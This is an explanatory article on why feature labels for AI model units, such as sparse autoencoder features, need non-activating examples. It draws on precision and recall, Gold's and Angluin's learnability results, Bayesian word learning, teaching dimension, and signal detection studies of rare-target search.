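# Why non-activating examples matter when people label the features of AI models

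## What a feature label claims and how it can be wrong

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behavior by looking at what happens inside it. Most current models are neural networks, large systems of simple arithmetic units whose settings are learned in training, so no designer can say in advance what any one part will do. To find out, researchers collect inputs that a part responds to, look for what those inputs have in common, and write a short description such as "Arabic script" or "the word *stop*". They can use these descriptions to search a model for a concept or trace how it arrived at an answer.

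A feature label can cover too much or too little. The examples a labeler sees determine which of these mistakes they can notice. Labelers usually see only inputs that activate the feature, without any that don't (*non-activating examples*).

### Features, activations and thresholds

A *feature* here means a single unit inside a model. Researchers can read its response to any input as a number, called its *activation*. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has a separate activation at every token.

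The simplest such unit is a neuron, but neurons are hard to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

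*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are a tool for undoing this overlap. An autoencoder, in the definition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives, is a network whose training pushes its output to match its input. An SAE does this for a model's internal state, under the further constraint that only a few of its own units may be active at a time. It takes the list of numbers x that one layer of the model produces at a token, and approximates it as a sum:

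x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is one feature's direction, and each f is that feature's activation on the input. The number of features K is usually much larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues broke down a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, though they studied a set of 4,096 most closely. Their training penalized both approximation error and total activation, and the second penalty drives most of the f's to exactly zero on any given input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the activation penalty and instead kept the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero. Their largest SAE had 16 million features, far more than people could label by hand.

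Activations vary in size, but a description either fits an input or does not, so comparing them requires a threshold above which the feature counts as active. Zero is the natural threshold for SAEs, and the SAE benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses it. Other units may have no natural zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts a neuron as active on the inputs that activate it most, for example the top 5%, and tunes that fraction on a small sample of neurons.

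The choice of activation threshold can change how well a label fits. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens. By their measure, 81% of the tokens that activated the feature were Arabic. The figure was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The label "Arabic script" therefore fits most of the feature's active tokens with a threshold of zero and nearly all of them with a threshold of 5.

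### How people label a feature

According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), the standard method starts by finding the inputs that activate a feature most. A labeler reads these *top-activating examples*, with the active parts marked, and writes a description. EleutherAI, a research group that released automatic labeling software in 2024, puts brackets around the most active tokens. In the examples for one of its sample features, the brackets are around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a reader would probably guess that the feature is about idioms.

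People label image features in much the same way. In a user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 initial participants looked at five top-activating images for each of two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. Each patch of an image was marked with a low, medium or high score, and participants tried to name the concept. Even with only two features, naming the concepts and then predicting scores on further images took 25 minutes on average.

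The best-known attempt to do this with the public was a game on the website Neuronpedia. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Players saw the strongest activations of one neuron at a time and either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. The game collected more than 10,000 explanations before it closed in early 2024. Half of them scored higher than GPT-4's explanations, although a language model did the scoring.

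Neuronpedia has since become a research platform, and its feature pages now include top activations, top logits, activation density and live testing. The logits show which words the feature makes more or less likely as the model's next output. Density is the share of tokens on which the feature activates, or its *base rate*. On one page for a feature of Google's Gemma 3, a Gemini model generated the label "binning and binomial distribution", the most strongly promoted words are forms of "bin", and the density is 0.055%, or about one token in 1,800. Even the histogram of activations on such a page samples only values above zero, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

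Visitors to Neuronpedia can vote on explanations, add their own, and type in any text to see whether the feature activates on it, according to its help page *SAE Features*. Typing in text lets a labeler find non-activating examples, but only ones the labeler thinks to try.

### The label as a prediction

Testing a label like "Arabic script" requires reading it as a precise claim about when the feature activates. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read a label as the claim that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs the label describes. Formally, for every input q in a test set, the activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q is in the set of inputs the label covers. For instance, the label "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2001" but not "pizza", so it is wrong if the neuron fails to activate on "2001" or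 activates on "pizza".

Each input then falls into one of four cells:

| | Feature activates | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Label covers the input** | hit | false alarm |
| **Label does not cover the input** | miss | correct rejection |

Two ratios summarize the errors:

- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the feature, and it is low when the label is too broad. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the label covers, and it is low when the label is too narrow. Neither formula counts correct rejections, which are inputs that the label doesn't cover and that don't activate the feature. For a feature that activates on one token in 1,800, correct rejections can make up nearly all inputs.

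Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. Raising it can turn some hits into false alarms but doesn't change which inputs the label covers, so precision can only fall or stay the same. Recall often rises, as it does for the Arabic feature, from 81% to 98%.

#### The word "stop"

Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier automated scoring method from OpenAI gave a high score to an explanation that covered every instance of "stop". Gao and colleagues object that this score depends disproportionately on recall, and they expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Neuronpedia's game used the same scoring method, so a player could beat GPT-4 with a label that was too broad.

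EleutherAI retells the example with "don't" and "won't", and adds the opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "stop" occurs 100 times in a collection of texts, six times after "don't" and four times after "won't", and that the feature activates on exactly those ten. The label "the word *stop*" covers all ten activations but also produces 90 false alarms, so its recall is perfect and its precision is 0.1. The label "*stop* after *don't*" produces no false alarms but covers only six of the ten activations, so its precision is perfect and its recall is 0.6.

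One GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia has two machine-written labels, one for instances of the word "stop" in various contexts and one for "phrases related to stopping or cessation". The second label implies that the feature activates on a sentence like "the rain ceased" and the first implies that it doesn't, so at least one of them must be wrong.

#### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues give a smaller example in which one can check every case. It has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates only on the first three, the pets.

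| Label | Images covered | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The label "pet" ties with "dog" on precision and with "animal" on recall, so neither measure alone can single it out. Oikarinen and colleagues use this example to motivate a set of sanity tests for scoring methods. One score that singles out "pet" is *intersection over union*, which divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of the two. It is 0.67 for "dog", 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

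A label can also be too broad and too narrow at once. "Dog or bear" covers three of the six images, with two hits and one false alarm, and it misses one image that activates the feature, so its precision and recall are both 0.67. Adding the missing case to the label would still leave the bear wrongly included.

#### When the terms swap

Some papers swap the meanings of precision and recall. So far, we have treated the feature's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. One can equally well treat the concept as the truth and the feature as its detector, which turns false alarms into misses and vice versa. *SynthSAEBench*, which builds artificial data with known underlying concepts, scores each SAE feature as a detector, so its precision corresponds to a label's recall and vice versa.

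| Quantity | With the label as prediction | With the feature as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered inputs that activate the feature | precision of the label | recall or sensitivity of the feature |
| Share of activating inputs that the label covers | recall of the label | precision of the feature, or in some papers its specificity |

Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific if the context is usually present when the feature is on, which is the recall of the label. In medical statistics, "specificity" means a different quantity, the share of actual negatives that a test correctly rejects.

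### What a page of activating examples leaves out

The standard page for the pet neuron would show a dog, a cat and another dog. A labeler who had chosen "dog" would see the cat and could correct the label. A labeler who had chosen "animal" would find that it fit every picture. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo would show that "animal" is too broad, but they are missing from the page because the neuron does not activate on them. More pictures of pets would not help. A page of activating inputs can contain misses, which are activating inputs outside the label, but not false alarms, which are inputs that fit the label but do not activate the neuron.

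Even among the tokens that activate a feature, the labeler sees only some of those the label misses, because the page usually shows the strongest activations. For the Arabic feature, almost every token with an activation above 5 is in Arabic script. The tokens that the label misses mostly have weaker activations, so a selection of top-activating examples would leave them out.

Asking other people to check a label against activating examples alone can't show whether the label is too broad. A common test shows raters highly activating inputs and asks whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that the resulting score is recall, so an overly broad label such as "animal" would get a perfect score. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, which is given a label and a set of activating examples and decides whether the label covers each one. Those decisions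 can identify only activating examples that the label fails to cover. The judge also rates how specific the label is, and is told to be conservative about vague wording such as "things" or "terms", but it has no non-activating inputs to check that rating against.

Text is a partial exception, because when a passage has its active tokens marked, the feature was inactive on the unmarked ones, or at least below the threshold for marking. If a passage contained both "don't stop" and "bus stop", with only the first marked, the labeler would have a counterexample to the broad label. But such passages turn up only by luck, and most unmarked tokens are words like "the" and "of", which no plausible label for the feature would have covered.

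To test a label for false alarms, someone has to give the model inputs that the label covers and check whether the feature activates. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, did this for an SAE feature that seemed to activate on words beginning with "z". He ran 427 such words from a Scrabble list through the model, and all of them activated the feature. This is good evidence against false alarms on single words, but it doesn't show whether the feature also activates on words that begin with other letters.

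Some features do worse. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, and measured how often the feature activated on them. They didn't use labels, so a badly worded label could not have caused a failure. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts. Some of these failures may occur because a neighboring feature responds to part of the concept instead. Bricken and colleagues saw this with the Arabic feature, which did not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-" where another Arabic feature did.

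The standard page shows none of these non-activating examples. A labeler who sees twenty passages containing "don't stop" or "won't stop" may well suspect that the word before "stop" matters. But the passages don't include "bus stop" or "stop sign", and until someone runs those phrases through the model, the label "the word *stop*" fits all the evidence.

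## Theory: what can be learned from positive examples alone

A simple model of learning explains why reading more passages with "don't stop" would not rule out the label "the word *stop*". In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described learning as a process of elimination, in which a learner starts with a set of candidate rules and removes those that conflict with each new example. Examples that belong to the category are called *positive*, and the rest are *negative*. For a feature, these are the activating and non-activating examples.

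A positive example rules out only the labels that fail to cover it, so positive examples can never rule out a label that is merely too broad. A single negative example can rule out such a label. For example, if "bus stop" does not activate the feature, any label that covers "bus stop" is too broad.

A careful learner might still reach the right label from positive examples, for instance by starting with a narrow guess and widening it only when an example doesn't fit. Whether this works depends on which labels are possible.

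### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from its sentences alone. In his setup, a language is a set of sentences, and the learner knows which languages are possible. The learner sees sentences from one of them, in any order, and every sentence of that language eventually appears. After each sentence the learner guesses the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is correct and never changes. In feature labeling, the language corresponds to the set of inputs a label covers, and each sentence corresponds to an activating example.

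Gold proved that for some collections of languages no learner can always succeed. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, state the result for a chain of finite sets, each inside the next, together with the set that combines them all:

L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ … and L∞ = L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ L₃ ∪ …

No algorithm can identify every set in this collection from positive examples. With both positive and negative examples, an algorithm can.

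For example, suppose a feature activates either on the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit or on all positive whole numbers. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the proof as a procedure that makes any learner fail. A teacher shows the learner the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses "only 1", then adds 2 until it guesses "1 to 2", then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the teacher keeps showing the numbers from that stage forever, and the learner never settles on the true label, which is the one for that stage. If the learner always makes the expected guess, it eventually sees every number, so the true label is "all positive whole numbers", but its guess keeps changing. Jumping to "all positive whole numbers" early doesn't help, because the learner will then stay with that guess even if the feature stops at 50.

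Negative examples solve the problem because the learner can guess "all whole numbers" until it sees a number that does not activate the feature, say 51. That leaves fifty possible limits, and the learner can then guess the lowest one that fits the positive examples so far.

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general result, also from Gold. A learner that eventually sees every input, each marked positive or negative, can identify the right member of any *countable* collection, meaning one whose members fit in a numbered list. All possible English labels fit in such a list. The learner guesses the first label on the list that agrees with all the examples so far. Any wrong label disagrees with the feature on some input, and once that input appears, the learner drops the label for good.

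In Gold's theorem, the difficulty of learning comes from how the possible labels relate to one another, not from the complexity of any particular label. The theorem applies to every learner, whatever its biases, strategy or memory. Johnson documents several misreadings of the theorem, including on both of these points.

But the theorem applies only to infinite collections. Kalavasis and colleagues note that positive examples are enough for any finite one. A labeler choosing among "dog", "pet" and "animal" could succeed by always guessing the narrowest label that fits. However, this guarantee assumes that every activating input eventually appears, and a page of twenty examples leaves most of them out.

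### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which positive examples are enough. Every label in the collection must have a *tell-tale set*, a finite set of examples that it covers and that no narrower label in the collection covers completely. In the notation of Li and colleagues, slightly simplified, every label g needs a finite set T ⊆ g such that no label f in the collection satisfies

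T ⊆ f ⊊ g

where f ⊊ g means that g covers everything f covers and more.

Among the labels "dog", "pet" and "animal", a single cat is a tell-tale set for "pet" because the narrower label "dog" doesn't cover it. A single bear is a tell-tale set for "animal" because neither "dog" nor "pet" covers it. The label "all whole numbers" has no tell-tale set if the other candidate labels include "1 to n" for every n. Any finite set of numbers has a largest member, and if that is 50, the narrower label "1 to 50" covers the whole set.

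A learner can use tell-tale sets to avoid labels that are too broad, by adopting a broad label only after seeing examples that no narrower label would cover. For the label "the word *stop*", such an example might be "bus stop", which the narrower label "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" would not cover. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), tell-tale sets must exist and the learner must have a way to find them. A labeler would therefore have to think of narrower labels to notice that the examples don't rule them out.

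This kind of caution protects against labels that are too broad, but it gives no reason to think a narrower label is more likely to be true.

### When missing examples count as evidence

Probability can supply that reason. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) imagine a learner who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could easily mean any dog. Then the learner hears the same word for three more Dalmatians. These examples rule out nothing new, because every category that included the first Dalmatian also includes the others. Still, "Dalmatian" now seems much more likely than "dog", because four random dogs all being Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence.

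Their model scores each hypothesis h by multiplying its plausibility beforehand, P(h), by the probability of the examples if h is true. If the n examples X are random draws from a category with s members, then

P(h | X) ∝ P(h) × 1/sⁿ

for every hypothesis that covers all the examples, and zero for the rest. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*: smaller categories make the same examples more probable, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

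Suppose a labeler at first finds three nested labels equally plausible. The labels cover 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs, and all the examples fall within the smallest set.

| Inputs the label covers | Likelihood of five examples | Probability after one example | Probability after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/10⁵ | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 100 | 1/10¹⁰ | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1/10¹⁵ | 0.009 | 0.0000000001 |

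After five examples, the narrowest label is 10 billion times as likely as the broadest. Even if the labeler had initially thought the broadest label a million times as plausible, the narrowest would now be ahead by 10,000 to 1. The labeler can infer this without seeing any non-activating examples, because if a broader label were true, the five examples would probably have included inputs that the narrowest label doesn't cover.

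To use this evidence, a labeler needs some idea of how large the broader category is. A fluent reader knows that "stop" often appears without "don't" or "won't" before it, so twenty passages that all have one stand out. Some machine learning methods use a similar comparison. Kalavasis and colleagues describe work on learning from positive examples and unlabeled ones, which may or may not belong to the category. Nearly all of these methods use the unlabeled examples to generate negative ones.

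The size principle also depends on how someone chose the examples. Suppose a researcher picks five inputs without regard to whether they activate the feature, runs them through the model, and finds that all five activate it. Each of the three labels covers all five inputs, so the result has a probability of 1 under each label. The labeler should therefore keep the original odds, no matter how many such examples there are.

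Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the size principle is only as rational as its assumption that examples are sampled at random. Lin's test did not meet that assumption, because he chose its 427 words for beginning with "z". It is therefore no coincidence that they share that letter. A later section covers laboratory experiments on whether people take into account how examples were sampled.

### Why top-activating examples can make labels too narrow

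Every input on a page of top-activating examples activates the feature, but the page is not a random sample of the inputs that do.

The invented feature from earlier activates on ten occurrences of "stop", six after "don't" and four after "won't". Suppose a labeler sees five of them, all after "don't". If the five were a random sample, they would be fairly strong evidence for the narrow label "*stop* after *don't*". There are 252 ways to choose five occurrences from ten but only 6 ways to choose five from six, so this set of five is 42 times as probable under the narrow label as under a label that covers all ten.

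Suppose that the feature activates slightly more strongly after "don't" than after "won't". The five strongest examples will then all follow "don't". The wider label predicts the same page as the narrow one, so the factor of 42 falls to 1. A labeler who mistakes the page for a random sample will probably choose the narrow label, which has a recall of only 0.6.

Selecting the strongest examples also weakens the evidence against labels that are too broad. A feature that activated on every "stop", but most strongly after "don't", would produce the same page. The absence of "bus stop" could therefore mean that the feature doesn't activate on it, or that it activates too weakly for the example to appear. The theory predicts that labelers who treat the page as a random sample will write labels that are too narrow, while those who don't could err in either direction.

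Five tokens drawn at random from those that activate the Arabic feature Bricken and colleagues studied would include at least one non-Arabic token about 65% of the time. If all five came from tokens with an activation above 5, this would happen about 10% of the time. A later section covers experiments on whether language models write narrower labels when they see only the strongest examples.

### Which examples correct which mistake

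People can use weaker activating examples to correct a label that is too narrow and non-activating examples to correct one that is too broad. The course notes *Version Space Search* give the same rule for learning by elimination, where the learner generalizes a candidate in response to positive examples and specializes it in response to negative ones.

Activating examples can show that a label is too narrow, but only non-activating examples can show that it is too broad. For example, the feature's weaker activations may include "won't stop", which counts against the label "*stop* after *don't*" but not against "the word *stop*". If the feature does not activate on "bus stop", that counts against "the word *stop*" but not against "*stop* after *don't*", which does not cover that phrase.

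Using only weaker activations may even push a labeler toward too broad a label. Xu and Tenenbaum consider a learner who sees four "feps", a Labrador, a golden retriever, a poodle and a basset hound, and becomes more confident that "fep" means "dog". A labeler who sees "don't stop", "won't stop" and "can't stop" might similarly conclude that the feature activates on any "stop". Seeing that "bus stop" does not activate it would prevent this mistake.

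Weaker activations can also include inputs that seem unrelated to the rest. The labeler then has to decide whether to widen the label or dismiss them as noise, and allowing for noise makes positive examples much less informative. Li and colleagues give an extreme case in which each possible label covers every input except one. If one positive example might be a mistake, a list of all the inputs is consistent with every label, so no learner can tell which label is right.

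### Examples on either side of a boundary

A few well-chosen positive and negative examples can be enough to identify a concept. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) ask how many examples a teacher who already knows the concept would have to give. For each concept in a collection, they take the smallest set of positive and negative examples that fits that concept and no other in the collection. The *teaching dimension* of the collection is the size of the largest of these sets.

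If a feature labeled "years between 2000 and 2003" activates on some unbroken range of years, four examples are enough to identify the range: the feature activates on 2000 and 2003 but not on 1999 or 2004. Any range that includes 2000 and 2003 also includes the years between them, so the two activating examples rule out misses. The two non-activating examples show that the range extends no further in either direction, so they rule out false alarms.

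Goldman and Kearns prove that in general no smaller set is enough. With only one positive year, the range could still be that year alone, and a single negative year can limit the range at only one end. For a box in d dimensions, the teacher needs 2 positive and 2d negative examples, one negative for each face.

Examples farther from the boundary help less. Once the labeler has seen that the feature activates on 2000 and 2003, 2001 and 2002 add nothing. If the latest non-activating year the labeler has seen before 2000 is 1850, the range could begin in any of the 150 years from 1851 to 2000.

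The same approach works for labels that combine several conditions. Suppose a feature activates only on the word "stop" when a negation comes before it. The positive example "don't stop" and the negative examples "don't go" and "do stop" show that both conditions matter, because each negative example violates just one of them. In the version Goldman and Kearns analyze, a label with r conditions requires r negative examples like these, and usually one positive example that has none of the irrelevant properties.

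*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways to find a threshold on a line that separates positive examples from negative ones. With n random examples, the error is roughly proportional to 1/n. If the learner can choose which points to test, the error can fall to about 1/2ⁿ, since each test can halve the remaining range. A teacher needs only two examples, one on each side of the threshold. Locating the threshold to within a thousandth of the line's length would take on the order of 1,000 random examples, about 10 chosen by the learner, or 2 chosen by a teacher.

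Nobody knows a feature's boundary in advance, so a labeler has no teacher who knows it. But a labeler who can run inputs through the model can choose what to test next.

If the labeler has a list of rival labels, the natural choice is to test the input that would eliminate the most of them. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the smallest set of examples that eliminates every rival is equivalent to minimum set cover, a well-known hard problem. Always taking the option that covers the most remaining cases comes within a logarithmic factor of the best solution to that problem.

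Some boundaries can be confirmed only by testing every example. Suppose someone wants to show that a feature activates on all 427 of Lin's words, and the alternatives are that it skips exactly one of them. Testing a word rules out only one alternative, so they have to test all 427.

### Why random non-activating examples seldom help

The easiest way to find non-activating examples is to pick inputs at random, since most inputs don't activate a typical feature. But a plausible label would cover few of these examples.

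Suppose that a feature activates on 1 input in 10,000, and that a broad label covers those inputs and others, 1 in 1,000 in all. The false alarms then make up 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009 of all inputs, and very nearly the same share of the non-activating ones. The chance that k random non-activating examples include at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)ᵏ

This chance is under 2% with twenty examples (k = 20), reaches one half at about k = 770, and takes more than 3,300 examples to reach 95%.

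Errors are even harder to catch this way when the label is closer to the truth. If the label covered 1 in 5,000 inputs, twice as many as the feature activates on, it would take about 6,900 random examples to have an even chance of finding a contradiction.

Sampling from the inputs that the label covers is far more efficient. For the label that covers 1 input in 1,000, nine in ten of those inputs don't activate the feature, so a single random one has a 90% chance of contradicting the label. With two, the chance that at least one contradicts it is 99%. For the label that covers 1 in 5,000, the first input still has a 50% chance. But the labeler needs a candidate label before anyone can look for inputs that fit it, and a different label may need different inputs.

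Even equal numbers of positive and negative examples can fail to separate two labels. Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021), in *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, built such sets on purpose. Each item had six yes-or-no properties, giving 64 possible items. In one trial, the rule "property 1 or property 2" competed with the rule "property 3 and property 4". Participants saw the 12 items that fit both rules as positive examples and the 12 that fit neither as negative examples, so all 24 were consistent with both rules. The rules disagreed about the other 40 items, and the researchers used some of those to find out which rule each participant had learned. Similarly, phrases like "bus stop" would separate the labels "the word *stop*" and "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*".

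## False alarms, misses and rare features

A labeler who learns that "bus stop" does not activate a feature might work out what the feature responds to, or might become more cautious about saying that anything activates it. Either change would reduce false alarms, but caution would also add misses. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets described in a 1966 book, distinguishes between these two changes.

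### Sensitivity and caution

Suppose a rater reads a label and uses it to judge whether the feature activates on each of many texts. The *hit rate* H is the share of activating texts that the rater judges to be activating. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of non-activating texts that the rater judges to be activating. If the rater follows the label exactly, H is the label's recall. F is harder to relate to precision, because precision depends on the number of false alarms relative to hits, while F is the number of false alarms relative to all non-activating texts.

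The theory assumes that each text gives the rater some impression of how well it fits, and that the rater says yes when this impression exceeds a cutoff k. The impressions follow two bell-shaped normal curves of equal spread, one for activating texts with mean μ₁ and one for non-activating texts with a lower mean μ₀. With everything measured in standard deviations, let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Then

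z(H) = μ₁ − k and z(F) = μ₀ − k

Subtracting these removes the cutoff, and averaging them locates it:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = μ₁ − μ₀

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = k − ½(μ₁ + μ₀)

The *sensitivity* d′ is the distance between the curves, which measures how well the rater tells the two kinds of text apart. The *criterion* c is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the curves, and is positive for a rater who leans toward no and negative for one who leans toward yes. A rater who accepts 84% of activating texts and 16% of non-activating ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

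### What an added example can change

Suppose that seeing a non-activating example cuts this rater's false-alarm rate from 0.16 to 0.07. Here are two ways that could happen:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the example | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The rater becomes more cautious | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| The rater learns the distinction | 0.93 | 0.07 | 3.0 | 0 |

Labelers could react in the same two ways. After seeing "bus stop", one might narrow the label to "*stop* after *don't*", which avoids the false alarm but misses "won't stop". Another might notice that "bus stop" has no negation and write "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", which avoids both errors.

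The false-alarm rate alone can't distinguish these reactions. Researchers could tell them apart by showing the extra example to a random half of the participants and then having everyone judge the same new texts. These would need to include activating texts that a narrow label would miss and non-activating texts that a broad label would cover. If H and F both fell and d′ stayed the same, the example only made people more cautious. If F fell and H held steady or rose, people learned something about the feature.

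Even d′ can mislead if the two curves have different spreads. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, discuss evidence that a related measure with a slope of 0.6 suits baggage inspection better. The slope is how far z(H) falls when z(F) falls by 1, and d′ assumes a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.6, the rater in the example could become more cautious until F was 0.01 and H was 0.58. The calculated d′ would rise from 2.0 to 2.5, although the rater's ability had not changed. Researchers could estimate the slope by asking raters for their confidence as well as a yes or no.

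When labels are nested, a label's breadth is like a criterion. Going from "animal" to "pet" to "dog" is like raising the cutoff. But labelers can also replace a label with a different one of the same breadth. "Dog or bear" and "pet" each cover three of the six images in the earlier example, yet only "dog or bear" produces errors. Raters also apply their own cutoffs when they read a label. Two people might disagree about whether "phrases related to stopping" covers "the rain ceased", so a rater's d′ and c depend on the rater as well as the label.

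### Why rare features need very few false alarms

Neither d′ nor c depends on how common activating inputs are, but precision does. Let π be the feature's base rate. Of N inputs, πN activate the feature, and the rater accepts πNH of them. The other (1 − π)N do not, and the rater accepts (1 − π)NF of those. Dividing the hits by everything the rater accepts gives

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

A rater with H = 0.95 and F = 0.01 has a d′ of about 4. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating inputs, the rater's precision is 0.95 / 0.96, or about 99%.

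Now suppose the feature activates on 1 input in 10,000. A million inputs then include 100 activating ones and 999,900 non-activating ones. The rater accepts 95 of the activating inputs and 9,999 of the non-activating ones, so precision is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%.

| Base rate | Precision if F = 0.01 | Precision if F = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,800 | 5% | 84% |
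| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 49% |

Such low base rates are normal for SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports that activating examples are less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each feature. The base rate also depends on what counts as one input. If a 32-token passage counts as activating when the feature activates on any of its tokens, a feature that activates on 1 token in 10,000 could activate on as many as 1 passage in about 310. At that rate, with the same H and F, precision would be about 23%.

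Balanced tests, which are common in practice, are still useful because researchers can measure H and F on them and then put the true base rate into the formula. But a very small F is hard to measure. If a label's F were 3%, it would still cover none of 100 random non-activating texts about 5% of the time, and its precision for a feature that activates on 1 input in 10,000 would be only about 0.3%. To rule out an F above 0.01% with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test about 30,000 non-activating texts and find no false alarms.

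Raters' mistakes also lower a label's measured precision. If a rater misread 1 non-activating text in 100, even a perfect label would appear to have a precision below 1%. A later section covers how often crowd raters make mistakes.

### People often miss rare targets

The formula treats H and F as fixed while the base rate changes. For people, they are not fixed.

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar pattern with 20 young adults who looked for tools among toys, birds, clothing and food. The ten who could not correct an answer missed 10% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did.

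The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their final miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Many of the misses therefore seem to have been hasty answers that people recognized as wrong a moment later. But with ten people in each group, the study could easily have failed to detect a smaller effect of rarity.

Experts also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer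 was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

The largest review of these experiments supports the idea that rarity mainly changes how cautious people are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched for targets that appeared on 40–60% of trials in one condition and 1–30% in the other. When targets were rarer, people's criteria were more conservative by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by an average of only 0.13, and the confidence interval included zero.

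The true shift in caution may be smaller. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects lacked usable data. Some evidence also suggests that caution is not the only cause. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) describes the effect as largely but not entirely a shift in criterion, and notes that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

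### Categories can widen when their members become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that rarity can also have the opposite effect. In their first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change their answers this way.

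The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, told them to stay consistent, and offered $10 bonuses to the most consistent participants. It reversed when blue dots became more common. In other studies, people judged more faces to be threatening as threatening faces became rarer, and rejected more of the ethically ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rarer.

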